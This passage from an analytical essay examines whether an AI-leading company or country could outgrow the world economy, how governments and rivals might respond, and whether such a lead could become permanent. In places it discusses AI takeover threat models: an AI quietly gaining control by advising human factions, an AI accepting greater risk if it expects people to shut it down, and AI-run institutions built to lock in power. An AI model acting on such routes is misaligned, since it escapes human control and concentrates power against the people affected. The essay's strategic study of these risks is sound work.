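Davidson had reasoned that once rivals had equally good AI, they would have more factories than the company, learn more from running them, and soon build better machines. The company would therefore have to overtake them before its AI advantage ended. He later decided that he had started counting that time too early, because the company doesn't have to begin with the AI that first reaches human level. It could use the much better systems available at the end of a software explosion, and by then it would have had more time to experiment with robots.

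This made him think a company had a better chance, though he would still bet against it. He suggested that a more plausible case would involve a six-month lead, about $250 billion of capital, and a doubling time that starts at a month and gets shorter. If the doubling time stayed at a month, the company would end up with $16 trillion, or 4% of the total. To reach $400 trillion in six months, it would have to double its capital every 17 days on average.

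A slow start matters less if growth accelerates. A commenter on Davidson's article pointed out that the initial doubling time in the nine-month case could be 2.4 months if the doubling time halved after every three doublings. That is still five times as fast as doubling every year.

### How fast machines could build machines

The best evidence on these doubling times comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder used American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys electricity, ore and machinery. Binder treated robots and chips as goods that these industries could also make, then calculated how fast the whole system could expand if it needed no human workers and reinvested everything it produced.

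The economy's calculated doubling time was about a year, or somewhat under two years with construction time included. If the economy reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months. If it stopped burning fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years. The calculation uses production methods from 2017 and assumes no new technology, so better machines could make growth faster.

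Today's economy grows much more slowly because new factories would have nobody to work in them. People consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots would cheaply remove the limit set by the supply of workers. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced a person earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

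Minerals would not be much of an obstacle, since mining is only about 1% of output. But the economy has few robots now, and the machine tools for making more are scarce. Binder expects total output to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. People would still do much of the physical work during this period. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* likewise describes a first phase in which AI directs human workers, before machines can build more machines without them.

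Binder estimated how fast an economy could physically grow. The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, objected that his analyses give very little evidence of how likely such growth is. The analyses also describe an economy that contains every industry it needs. A company with $1 trillion of data centres and robot factories could not grow at that rate without buying steel, power and machine tools from others. It would compete with every other investor for these inputs, and Binder expects input prices to rise at first.

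Countries do much better than companies in this calculation. Binder notes that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. If the rest of the world did not grow, two doublings would take the United States from 25% of world output to 57%, but Davidson's company only from 0.25% of world capital to 1%. However, a country that had just begun to automate would not yet be doubling its output every year, so it would gain much less in its first two years.

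The need for factories could also favour a country that doesn't have the best AI. In the same Forethought discussion, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill consider whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the race to build automated industry. China, with its large industrial base, would be the obvious candidate.

### Who collects the gains from trade

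Trade could hold a leader back because the leader's suppliers have to agree to the price. In Davidson's example, a leading AI company wants to combine its AI with ASML's knowledge to make better chip-making machines. ASML has no close competitor and could wait six months to work with the second-best AI company instead.

Suppose ASML and the AI company could together make machines worth $100 billion. Without ASML, the AI company could make only $10 billion worth. ASML could get $70 billion by waiting for the rival. That leaves $20 billion to bargain over. If they split it evenly, ASML ends up with $80 billion and the AI company gets only $20 billion, despite being far ahead in AI.

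The company could try to manage without ASML, but Davidson expects this to delay it by many months. ASML's factories took years of its suppliers' output to build, and it keeps some of its secrets on offline machines and in its employees' heads. A rival that worked with ASML in the meantime could close part of the gap.

If the AI company had a lasting monopoly on AI, ASML would have no rival to wait for. The two companies would then split $90 billion, and the AI company's total would rise from $20 billion to $55 billion. Most suppliers are also easier to replace than ASML. A company that can choose among many producers of steel or electric motors can make them compete for its business and keep nearly all the gains.

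Kokotajlo thinks the leader would win such contests. A company with vastly superhuman AI could steal ASML's data, buy the company, hire away its staff, or offer its suppliers more money. It could keep its best AI for itself and sell the next best, using the income from software, drugs and video games to buy minerals and labour. With those it would build a robot industry that eventually needed nothing from outside. Once the company no longer wanted anything its suppliers sell, the money they had earned from it would be of little use to them.

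Kokotajlo put the chance at between 5% and 50% that AI systems could go from a software explosion to tiny self-reproducing machines in under three months by renting or buying thousands of existing laboratories. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5%. He thought Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that a leader could sabotage its rivals for years, which would leave suppliers with nobody else to deal with.

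Competition between AI companies would have the opposite effect. If several companies offered similar systems, a German manufacturer could choose the cheapest and keep most of the gains. One reply to Davidson was that there would be few such companies and that superintelligent systems could coordinate on prices. Kokotajlo also compared the situation to European colonists, who built mines and railways on other people's land and collected much of the profit. The comparison shows that owning land and labour doesn't guarantee a good price for them. But the colonists often relied on force, so the comparison is poor evidence about what a company could gain by trade alone.

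### What AI companies depend on now

The leading AI companies in 2026 are far from self-sufficient. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to pay $895.4 billion for future purchases and leases, and expected to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing not included in that total. A week later, the company raised the total to $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), most of it is for computing, and $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than the company's annualised revenue of $68 billion.

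These contracts give Anthropic a claim on computing power that its rivals might otherwise use. But if the suppliers don't deliver, Anthropic has little to sell. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that a company short of computing power would have to limit usage, temporarily turn away new customers, or pay more elsewhere. The commitments are also not all firm. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion, about a quarter of the total, is subject to conditions or rights to terminate.

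Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes three of Anthropic's largest contracts with suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. Google and the chip designer Broadcom are to supply it with about 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity from 2027. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Google competes with Anthropic, and Amazon both invests in Anthropic and develops its own models. If Anthropic seemed about to outgrow everyone, its suppliers would be well placed to ask for a larger share of the gains.

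The suppliers depend on others too. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to data centres, leases and energy (Stanciuc, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, 2026). Of this, $1.3 trillion is for leases and $1.9 trillion is for other purchases (凤凰网, *AI基建掀起军备竞赛*, 2026). Alphabet's commitments alone exceed $1 trillion, nearly eight times the figure a year earlier. Some of the money is for unrelated things, such as Meta's consumer devices and the rights to films and other content. Some of Meta's leases run for 30 years.

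Adding Anthropic's $900 billion to the $3 trillion would overstate the AI industry's capital, because it would count some of the same spending twice. The companies also don't own the buildings they lease. Even if the five companies spent all $3.2 trillion on buying machines and factories outright, together they would gain less than 1% of the world's physical capital.

### Control of AI and control of output

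Production requires physical capital as well as AI, so a company could control all the advanced AI and still produce only a small share of the world's output. People who expect one AI company to dominate sometimes overlook this, reasoning that AI will do nearly all the world's work and that whoever controls it will therefore control nearly all the output. Suppose a company has the only advanced AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the AI made each of the company's machines ten times as productive as anyone else's, the company would produce about 2.4% of the world total. To match everyone else's combined output, it would need machines 400 times as productive, or the use of other people's machines on terms that let it keep most of what they made.

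One can usually recognise this mistake because the evidence is about model quality, computing power or the number of AI workers, while the conclusion is about the whole economy. The argument leaves out who owns the factories, power stations and materials, and what the owners would charge.

One can check a particular claim by listing the inputs the group would need to keep growing and finding out who owns each one, how long the group would take to replace it, and who else the owner could sell to. An input that many firms sell is a minor problem, even if the group has none of its own. But the group could lose most of its gains if an input has only one seller, that seller could sell to a rival instead, and the input would take years to replace.

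The group would need less from the rest of the world as it built its own industry. A company that buys motors, chips and electricity depends on its suppliers, however good its AI is, until its own machines can make all of these. A useful test of independence is whether the group could keep growing if everyone else stopped selling to it. Anthropic could not have done so in 2026, because it rented most of the computers that ran its models.

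## How governments and rivals could respond

All the overtaking times so far assume that everyone else leaves the leader alone. But until the leader passes half of the world total, the others combined have more than it does, and they could use that advantage to stop it. To succeed, they would have to notice in time and be able to do something about it, and enough of them would have to agree to act.

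In a 2019 post, Kokotajlo argued against the view that coalitions would offset any frontrunner's advantage. A weakness in that view is that countries would have to agree to join forces. If a leader has 30% of world output and countries with only two-fifths of the remaining 70% unite, their coalition has 28%, slightly less than the leader.

Some people project a leader's growth for a decade without mentioning how anyone would react. Others make the opposite mistake of claiming that governments would never allow such growth, without saying which government would act, what it would see, or how long it would need.

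### A government against a company

In the 2014 discussion led by Grace, Christiano expected other powers to confiscate a dominant firm's assets rather than let it take theirs. He expected this because AI looked better suited to production than to war, which also takes large investments in personnel and equipment. He granted that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with a completely unprepared world, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

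In 2026 the US government twice used its power against a leading developer. The first dispute began because Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the court's opinion. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave the company three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude, and it refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

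An appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse expects it to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The second intervention was much faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that at 5:21 pm on 12 June the company received an order to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It disagreed with the order but announced the same day that it was disabling both models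 for every customer.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) explain in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model, and that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time. The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 on 30 June after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

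These events support Christiano's view that a state can overpower a leading company, since Anthropic took its best products off the market within hours of receiving one letter. But Anthropic obeyed, so the events don't show what would happen if a company or an AI resisted. The government also did not confiscate anything, and the June order did not affect access to Anthropic's other models.

In both cases, officials reacted to something they could see, a contract or a public release. Neither case tests whether they would notice a company growing powerful through systems it kept to itself. The June order would also have left Anthropic's American staff free to use the models for research. It might still have slowed that research considerably, because as much as 70% of the technical staff at the leading laboratories is foreign-born, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, though some of those people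 are presumably American citizens.

Governments can also take a stake in a company. China's government holds special stakes, called golden shares, in leading AI firms, and a bill from US Senator Bernie Sanders would give the public half of each frontier laboratory. A public stake would change who profits from the company and perhaps who runs it, but the company could still grow as fast as before. If a government seized the whole company, it would also acquire the company's lead, and every test would then have to be repeated for the country.

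### A small group in control of a state

Kokotajlo responds to arguments like Christiano's by saying that small groups often gain control of much larger ones. When other participants in Grace's discussion objected that the Spanish conquerors had needed local allies, he answered that an AI would have allies too. A takeover might look like a war between human factions, one of which relied on an AI for advice, and people might realise only afterwards that the AI was in charge.

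Gaining control of a state would save a company years of growth. At a growth gap of 100 percentage points, a company with 0.05% of world output would need about six and a half years to reach the size of the US economy, which is about 500 times larger. A group that controlled the American government could tax and direct much of that economy immediately.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if an AI could overpower other countries' armies, the few people who controlled it would also have a decisive advantage over their own country, making a successful coup far more likely. Those people might run a company, lead a government project or belong to the security services.

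Division within the state weakens Christiano's argument and strengthens Kokotajlo's. The American government was somewhat divided in 2026, when the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore its models while the Pentagon was still removing them. This falls far short of a company controlling a government, but anyone who relies on the state to stop a company should check which officials could give the order and whether they depend on the company's AI to do their jobs.

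### Deterrence by sabotage

There is no world government, so only other countries could stop one country from outgrowing the rest of the world. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would sabotage a country's attempt to build superintelligence alone, because they would feel threatened whether that country kept control of the AI or lost it. They would disable the project before it was finished, covertly if possible and by attacking data centres if necessary. Countries that expected this would not try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the leading powers are already in it.

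Their case depends on AI projects being easy to damage and hard to protect. A large data centre is visible and fragile. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. They propose that rivals make clear what they would treat as a threat and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves customers. They cite as a precedent that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did so, so the example is better evidence that states consider such attacks than that they carry them out.

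Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. The probability given for each claim assumes that the earlier claims are true.

1. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence (about 70%).
2. China would then take action that delayed American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
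3. The United States would back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that deterrence works as proposed. Multiplying only the first two gives 42%, which by Delaney's definitions is the chance of a delay of at least six months, whether or not the United States then backs down. Such a delay might not end the American lead. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped.

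A rival would also struggle to decide when to act. A nuclear strike is a distinct event, but a country can expand its AI projects gradually, without any single step that seems to justify an attack. Delaney replies that unclear limits can still deter. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if NATO countries never shot aircraft down.

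China might also prefer to keep copying American technology. If it expected to stay only a few months behind, it would have little reason to risk a war. It would have the strongest reason to attack if it thought it could no longer catch up, but by then the United States might be better able to defend itself.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that deterrence would last. Attacks on large data centres would not stop people from finding better algorithms or designing better chips, so eventually a country could make the same progress with smaller, more scattered facilities. The leader might also use its AI to defend its computers so well that covert sabotage stopped working. Its rivals could then threaten it only with missiles, and a mistaken belief about what was happening in one data centre could start a nuclear war.

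### When a lead gives military dominance

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it both produced an extremely rapid leap in military power and could stop rivals from retaliating with nuclear weapons. If the leader pulled ahead gradually, rivals could build their own systems or see the danger early enough to intervene.

Secrecy is unlikely to protect the leader in an AI race from its rivals. A large project uses a great deal of electricity, equipment and staff, all of which rivals can monitor. If they can also steal its research, they can keep up; otherwise, they have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see few ways for a country to race without a serious risk of war. One is for its rival to believe that it might still win, but that would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

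Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether reaching one particular level of AI capability would bring dominance. If capability were measured in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. The leader would have to build a wide gap while its rivals were trying to steal its models. The major laboratories' security probably reaches only the second or third level on a five-level scale, whose highest level would stop a determined state. A very fast intelligence explosion could open such a gap in capability, but it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

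The threat of nuclear retaliation is the harder obstacle to domination. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Rodriguez that a country cannot fully impose its will on a rival that could answer an attack with a devastating nuclear strike. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence over Russia on matters over which Russia would risk nuclear war. A country could therefore outgrow the rest of the world and still be unable to dominate it.

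To remove this obstacle, the leader would have to destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, prevent the rival from using them, or intercept them. Even a high chance of finding each weapon can leave a large risk of missing one. If the rival had ten submarines at sea and the leader had a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance of finding all ten would be only about 60%. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The leader also could not rehearse the attack against the real target, and the rival could often respond with cheap measures such as decoys.

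AI might still leave a rival exposed for a time. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast other states adapt. Other states would notice if the leader filled the oceans with sensors or built huge missile defences, but might not notice if it became much better at analysing the intelligence it already collected. Even then, the leader would need time to test the new methods and change its military plans.

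Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns that deterrence. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would have little protection from subnuclear dominance. Nuclear weapons are also a poor defence against being outgrown, because a government can credibly threaten nuclear war to prevent an invasion, but hardly to stop a rival's economy from growing faster than its own.

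Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that being "merely much more powerful" is not enough to subdue even a weak country. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed in all three. These wars are good evidence about countries that limit the harm they are willing to do, but weaker evidence about a ruthless government or an AI that doesn't care about people, since Mateusz is asking whether a country could dominate others at an "acceptable moral cost".

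If winning is dangerous, rivals might agree not to race. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a game in which two states each score 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. But if it valued racing alone at 11, it would do better to race whatever the other did. Agreement therefore depends on both governments believing that even the winner would face war, loss of control or a coup, and on each being able to check what the other is doing.

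### Limiting what others can buy

The leader can also act against its rivals. Davidson considers a bloc, such as the United States and its allies, trying to pull further ahead by restricting what it sells to everyone else.

The bloc's growth advantage depends heavily on whether the excluded countries trade with one another. Suppose the bloc has 55% of world output and, as in Davidson's simple model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If the other countries trade freely with one another, the bloc grows only 1.2 times as fast as they do. If they split into two equal groups that don't trade with each other, it grows 2.4 times as fast as each group.

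The United States has controlled sales of chip-making equipment to China since 2019 and of advanced AI chips since 2022. In January 2025 it also capped sales of those chips to most other countries, but later dropped the rule. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that countries kept a generation behind might try to join the favoured group, move closer to China, or form their own bloc. Moving closer to China or forming a bloc could create the united opposition that the leader needs to avoid.

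American policy has since become less strict in some respects. Babic and Wong (2026) report that in December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, with a 25% fee on each sale. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the Chinese government then discouraged its laboratories from buying them, to push demand towards Chinese chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China isn't racing to build the best AI regardless of the consequences. It could also mean China is preparing for a longer race and doesn't want to depend on the United States.

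Analysts disagree about whether the controls work. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed despite three years of tightening. Feith, in an article for the Hudson Institute, argues that Chinese chips are falling further behind, largely because of the controls. Both could be right, because the first claim is about models and the second is about hardware. Chinese developers release models only months behind the best American ones, but China has received about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States. The controls seem to have limited the amount of AI China can run more than the quality of its models.

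Restrictions also give other countries a reason to find new suppliers. The day after the US government restricted Fable 5, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone could download, and promoted it as free of borders. Other countries can impose restrictions too. China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that go into many motors and electronics, so a bloc that hoped to build robots faster than everyone else would first need another source.

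### Power with much less than half

A group might not need to outgrow the rest of the world to take power. Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that a sudden leap to vastly superhuman intelligence would be enough for an AI to dominate the world, but might not be necessary. Where attacking is easier than defending, a small edge in one crucial ability could be enough, even if the AI were no better than people at most other things and produced a tiny share of world output.

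The main limit on an AI destroying human society is what it would need afterwards. If it depended on power stations and factories that people run, it would destroy its own supplies. It would need to be able to rebuild them, or to harm its opponents while sparing what it used. Sotala adds that an AI might accept more risk if it expected people to shut it down. An AI that cared about living people would also have fewer options than one that didn't.

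The commenter who thought Christiano's 10,000-fold gain was too strong a requirement also suggested that a project could dominate the economy by stealing faster than the world economy grows. World output rises by nearly $8 trillion a year, so the project would have to steal more than 100 times Anthropic's current revenue every year without provoking a response that stopped it. A group that already controlled a government might take that much through taxes, but it is hard to imagine a company doing so unnoticed.

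A company could match the world's military spending sooner than it could match the world's economy. Suppose that military budgets add up to 2.5% of world output. At a growth gap of 100 points, a company with 0.05% of world output would reach that size in about four years, and half of world output in about seven and a half. Equal spending would not make it as strong as the world's armies, which have accumulated weapons and training over decades. But a government that waited until the company was close to half of world output could easily be too late.

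### How much time a government would have

In the table, a company's own government has to stop it before it reaches 2.5% of the world total. In the slow case, the company starts with 0.05% of world output and has a growth gap of 100 points. In the fast case, it starts with $1 trillion of physical capital, which doubles every month, as Davidson imagined.

The two response times come from the American government's disputes with Anthropic. In the Pentagon dispute, 190 days passed between Hegseth's demand and the deadline for removing Claude. In June, the government acted three days after the models came out, and Anthropic complied at once. The time left for noticing is the time it takes to reach 2.5% minus the time needed to decide and act.

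| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 2.5% | 3.9 years | 3.4 months |
| Time to reach half | 7.5 years | 8.6 months |
| Time left to notice, if deciding and acting take 190 days | 3.4 years | None |
| Time left to notice, if they take three days | 3.9 years | 3.3 months |

In the slow case, even a slow-moving government would have more than three years to notice, and a company that grew this fast would be in the news the whole time. The outcome would depend mostly on whether officials wanted to stop the company, and they might not if it was bringing in tax revenue and keeping the country ahead of its rivals. Other governments could not order an American company to stop, so they would have to use trade restrictions or sabotage.

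In the fast case, the government would have to act more like it did in June. The new factories would be easy to notice, since the company would own $8 trillion of capital after three months. But officials would have to make a huge decision within weeks about something they had never seen, whereas in June they only had to restrict two products, which the company expected to get back.

The government would gain time if it noticed the company's AI before the factories appeared. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe an American executive order from June 2026 that created a voluntary 30-day review of new models before release. Thirty days is almost a third of the time available in the fast case, and a company could avoid the review by keeping its best system for its own use. Inspectors would have to examine the systems laboratories use internally as well as those they plan to sell. Even a response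 as quick as the one in June would come too late for an AI that could outgrow the world in three days, which is the exception Grace allowed.

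## Whether the lead would be permanent

A group that outgrew everyone else before anyone could stop it might still lose its lead later. The usual reason given is that technology may have limits. Once the leader reaches them, the others can catch up, much as other countries caught up with Britain by adopting its industrial methods. After that, each group's share of world output depends on how much land, energy and minerals it controls, because every group can use them equally well.

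Suppose a country has a quarter of the world's resources but produces 90% of its output. Its technology must then produce 27 times as much per unit of resources as everyone else's. The country's share of output falls to half when the others become a third as productive as it is, and to a quarter when they catch up fully.

The same limits could protect a lead. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that once people have discovered nearly everything, new inventions will no longer upset the existing order. Followers can still catch up, but nobody can overtake the leader with a better idea. The division of resources at that point could therefore last a very long time, so a leader that wants to stay ahead has reason to acquire resources before the others catch up.

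### Claiming the sun's energy

A leader could try to buy mines and land, but their owners might refuse to sell. In his article for Forethought, Davidson considers resources that nobody owns yet, above all solar energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that collected 0.1% of the total would have about two million times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

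Davidson imagines that the United States has 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. If it claims 90% of the solar system's resources while it is ahead, it can keep about 90% of output after other countries catch up, since Earth's resources are tiny in comparison. If it waits until they have caught up, it may get only a quarter. The advantage from the claim can outlast the technological lead because other countries can use the same inventions but can't collect sunlight that the United States is already collecting.

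Claiming resources in space is much easier than using them. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a rough guess of 20 to 60 years to build a full Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar panels orbiting the sun. In an earlier plan by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, mining the material takes 31 years, with 99% of it mined in the last four. A rival six months behind the leader would have the same technology for nearly all of that time. One commenter thought the mining could take about four years if the machines doubled in number every month, but that is still much longer than six months. The leader would therefore need other countries to respect its claim, or a way to keep them out.

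Nobody is close to doing this in 2026. Even data centres in orbit depend on SpaceX's Starship rocket cutting launch costs to about $100 per kilogram or less, according to Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space*.

The leader would also have to defend its collectors against rivals with equally good weapons. MacAskill thinks star systems may be far easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever got them first could keep them indefinitely. The Forum post's guess is that a defender would need only a fifth of the attacker's energy. At that ratio, a group with a sixth of the energy could hold off everyone else combined. But the same ratio would protect its rivals, so a leader with 60% could not take the other 40% from a united opponent. The guess applies to wars between developed star systems, where weapons take years to arrive. According to the post, attackers would probably have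 the advantage before anyone has built many collectors.

### Taking more than a proportional share

Claiming resources in proportion to output can make an existing lead permanent, but it can't create one. If a country with 60% of output claims 60% of the solar system, its share stays the same. Davidson leaves open whether a country could claim much more than its share of output. It could if solar collectors supplied the power to build more collectors, and if unclaimed space went to whoever got there first.

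The Forum post estimates that an initial set of collectors would grow about 80-fold in four years, doubling every 7.6 months on average. Suppose one country makes a quarter of the world's initial investment and everyone else makes the rest later. Everyone's collectors then grow at the same rate until there is no room left.

| Country's head start | Final share, doubling every 7.6 months | Final share, doubling every month |
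|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| 6 months | 37% | 96% |
| 1 year | 50% | 99.9% |
| 3 years | 90% | Almost 100% |

At the slower rate, the country needs a one-year head start to get half of the energy and a three-year head start to get 90%. At the faster rate, a six-month head start is enough to get almost all of it.

A commenter on the post doubted that such head starts would occur, because no group that has the technology would wait a year if waiting meant losing the solar system. Money would not be much of an obstacle to catching up. In the post's example, a rival that starts four years late has to invest $40 billion to match an original $500 million. The $40 billion is about 4% of what companies spend on AI chips and data centres in a year, though building and launching so much equipment quickly might be impossible. Rivals could also place their collectors closer to the sun and shade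 the first mover's, which would favour the most heat-resistant design over the earliest one. Davidson commented that Earth might have so much room for growth that one group would win before anyone needed to go to space.

A shorter head start could be enough if a country kept its rivals out of space. Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, introduces a November 2026 podcast episode on why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying, and how rivals might fight back by jamming, hacking, firing lasers from the ground or striking launch sites. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests restricting or delaying claims on resources in space, partly to prevent a temporary technological lead from becoming permanent material superiority. An enforceable agreement to divide the solar system equally would block Davidson's route, but countries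 would have to reach it before one of them was strong enough to ignore it.

### The precedent problem

A bloc with more than half of world output can outgrow the rest if it stops trading with them and they cannot copy its technology. Davidson considers the objection that people might prefer not to form such a bloc if they foresee that a majority of its members could then do the same to the others. For example, if 100 people each control 1% of output, 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the remaining 25, and so on.

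If the process ran to the end, two people would each have half of everything. If chance decided who was excluded in each round, a member of the original 51 would have about a 4% chance of being one of those two. The member's average share would rise from 1% to about 2%, but with about a 96% chance of ending up with almost nothing. Davidson replies that some people accept such risks. For example, they stage coups even though a coup sets a precedent for removing them later. This reasonably describes ambitious officers, but a bloc of 51 would also need many cautious members.

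The economist Gordon Tullock had made a similar argument about military juntas, which he thought would keep excluding members until one man was left. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin quote him in their work on how ruling groups form when nobody can make binding promises. In their model, from *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), a ruling group must be strong enough to defeat any challenger and must contain no part that could break away and rule alone. An earlier version, *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), shows that under majority rule a group of three can be stable but a group of two generally cannot.

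One can apply this reasoning to Davidson's 100 people, if their shares differ very slightly:

- A pair is unstable because the stronger member can exclude the weaker one.
- A group of three is stable. Two members could exclude the third, but the weaker of them would be next, so that person refuses.
- Groups of four, five and six are unstable because the three strongest members can exclude the rest.
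- A group of seven is stable because any majority of it would have four to six members, and groups of those sizes are unstable.

The next stable sizes are 15, 31 and 63. A bloc of 51 would split, since 31 of its members could exclude the other 20, but a bloc of 63 could outgrow the other 37 and stay together. In this model, foresight therefore makes the winning bloc larger but doesn't prevent the first split. The result depends on everyone reasoning perfectly and knowing everyone else's strength, so it is better evidence that the splitting can stop than of where it would stop.

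Davidson prefers replies based on ideology and government. Democracies might unite to outgrow authoritarian countries, and no part of their bloc would later have as strong a reason to exclude the rest. This is plausible for a while, but shared beliefs don't guarantee unity. China and the Soviet Union were both communist and still became enemies in the 1960s.

If a single country outgrew the world, its government could stop half of the economy from breaking away. This is a good answer to the precedent objection, but people could still fight over who controls the government. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) lists palace coups, the breakdown of a ruler's support coalition, and mass protests among the threats to non-democratic regimes. A new ruler might keep the country's lead, but a small group that had used the country to take over the world would have lost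 its own lead.

Davidson also suggests that countries could use AI to credibly promise never to split. MacAskill describes how this might work for two countries, which would build all their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty and inspect each other's systems to confirm it. Nobody can yet read an AI system's goals from its internal workings well enough for this. If people learned how, all 100 holders could just as easily use the same method to promise not to outgrow one another.

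### Whether the winners would stay together

Disagreement inside the winning group would not necessarily end its lead. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a singleton as able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its territory, including taxes. A singleton could still contain many groups with different aims, as a democracy does. The lead would be at risk only if some part could leave and take its resources with it.

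Expanding into space makes a leader more likely to lose its lead, because the places where it sends people or machines to collect energy could become independent. By Bostrom's definition, a world government is not a singleton if there are independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

Copies of one AI all start with the same goals, but the leader would still have to check that those goals had not changed, because copies that do different work learn different things. Messages within the solar system take hours at most, so regular checks would be possible. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so a question and its answer would take over eight years. According to the Forum post, values would probably drift apart between star systems for this reason.

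Identical goals can also produce conflict. MacAskill imagines Stalin creating AI copies of himself and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with them, so that the regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. But if Stalin wanted to be in charge himself, each copy might want to be in charge too, and the government would consist entirely of rivals. Copies would be much more reliable if they wanted to keep a particular constitution or leader in place, whichever copy did the work.

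Many regimes have ended because their rulers died and the heirs wanted different things. AI systems don't age, and MacAskill expects that people may also live much longer and may be able to choose the values of the minds that come after them. A regime that had designed its citizens to approve of it would not need to spy on them. This would remove one common cause of change, but only if the first designers got the values right, because every successor would inherit their mistakes.

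### Institutions run by AI

The most detailed argument for permanence comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which MacAskill summarises. They say that a feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run outcome goes from very uncertain to much less uncertain. For example, suppose a dominant power wants its constitution to last. It could take four steps:

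1. Train an AI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AI the means to enforce it, such as control over every military and police robot.
3. Store copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident destroys them all.
4. Restart the original from time to time, to check that later versions still interpret the constitution as it did.

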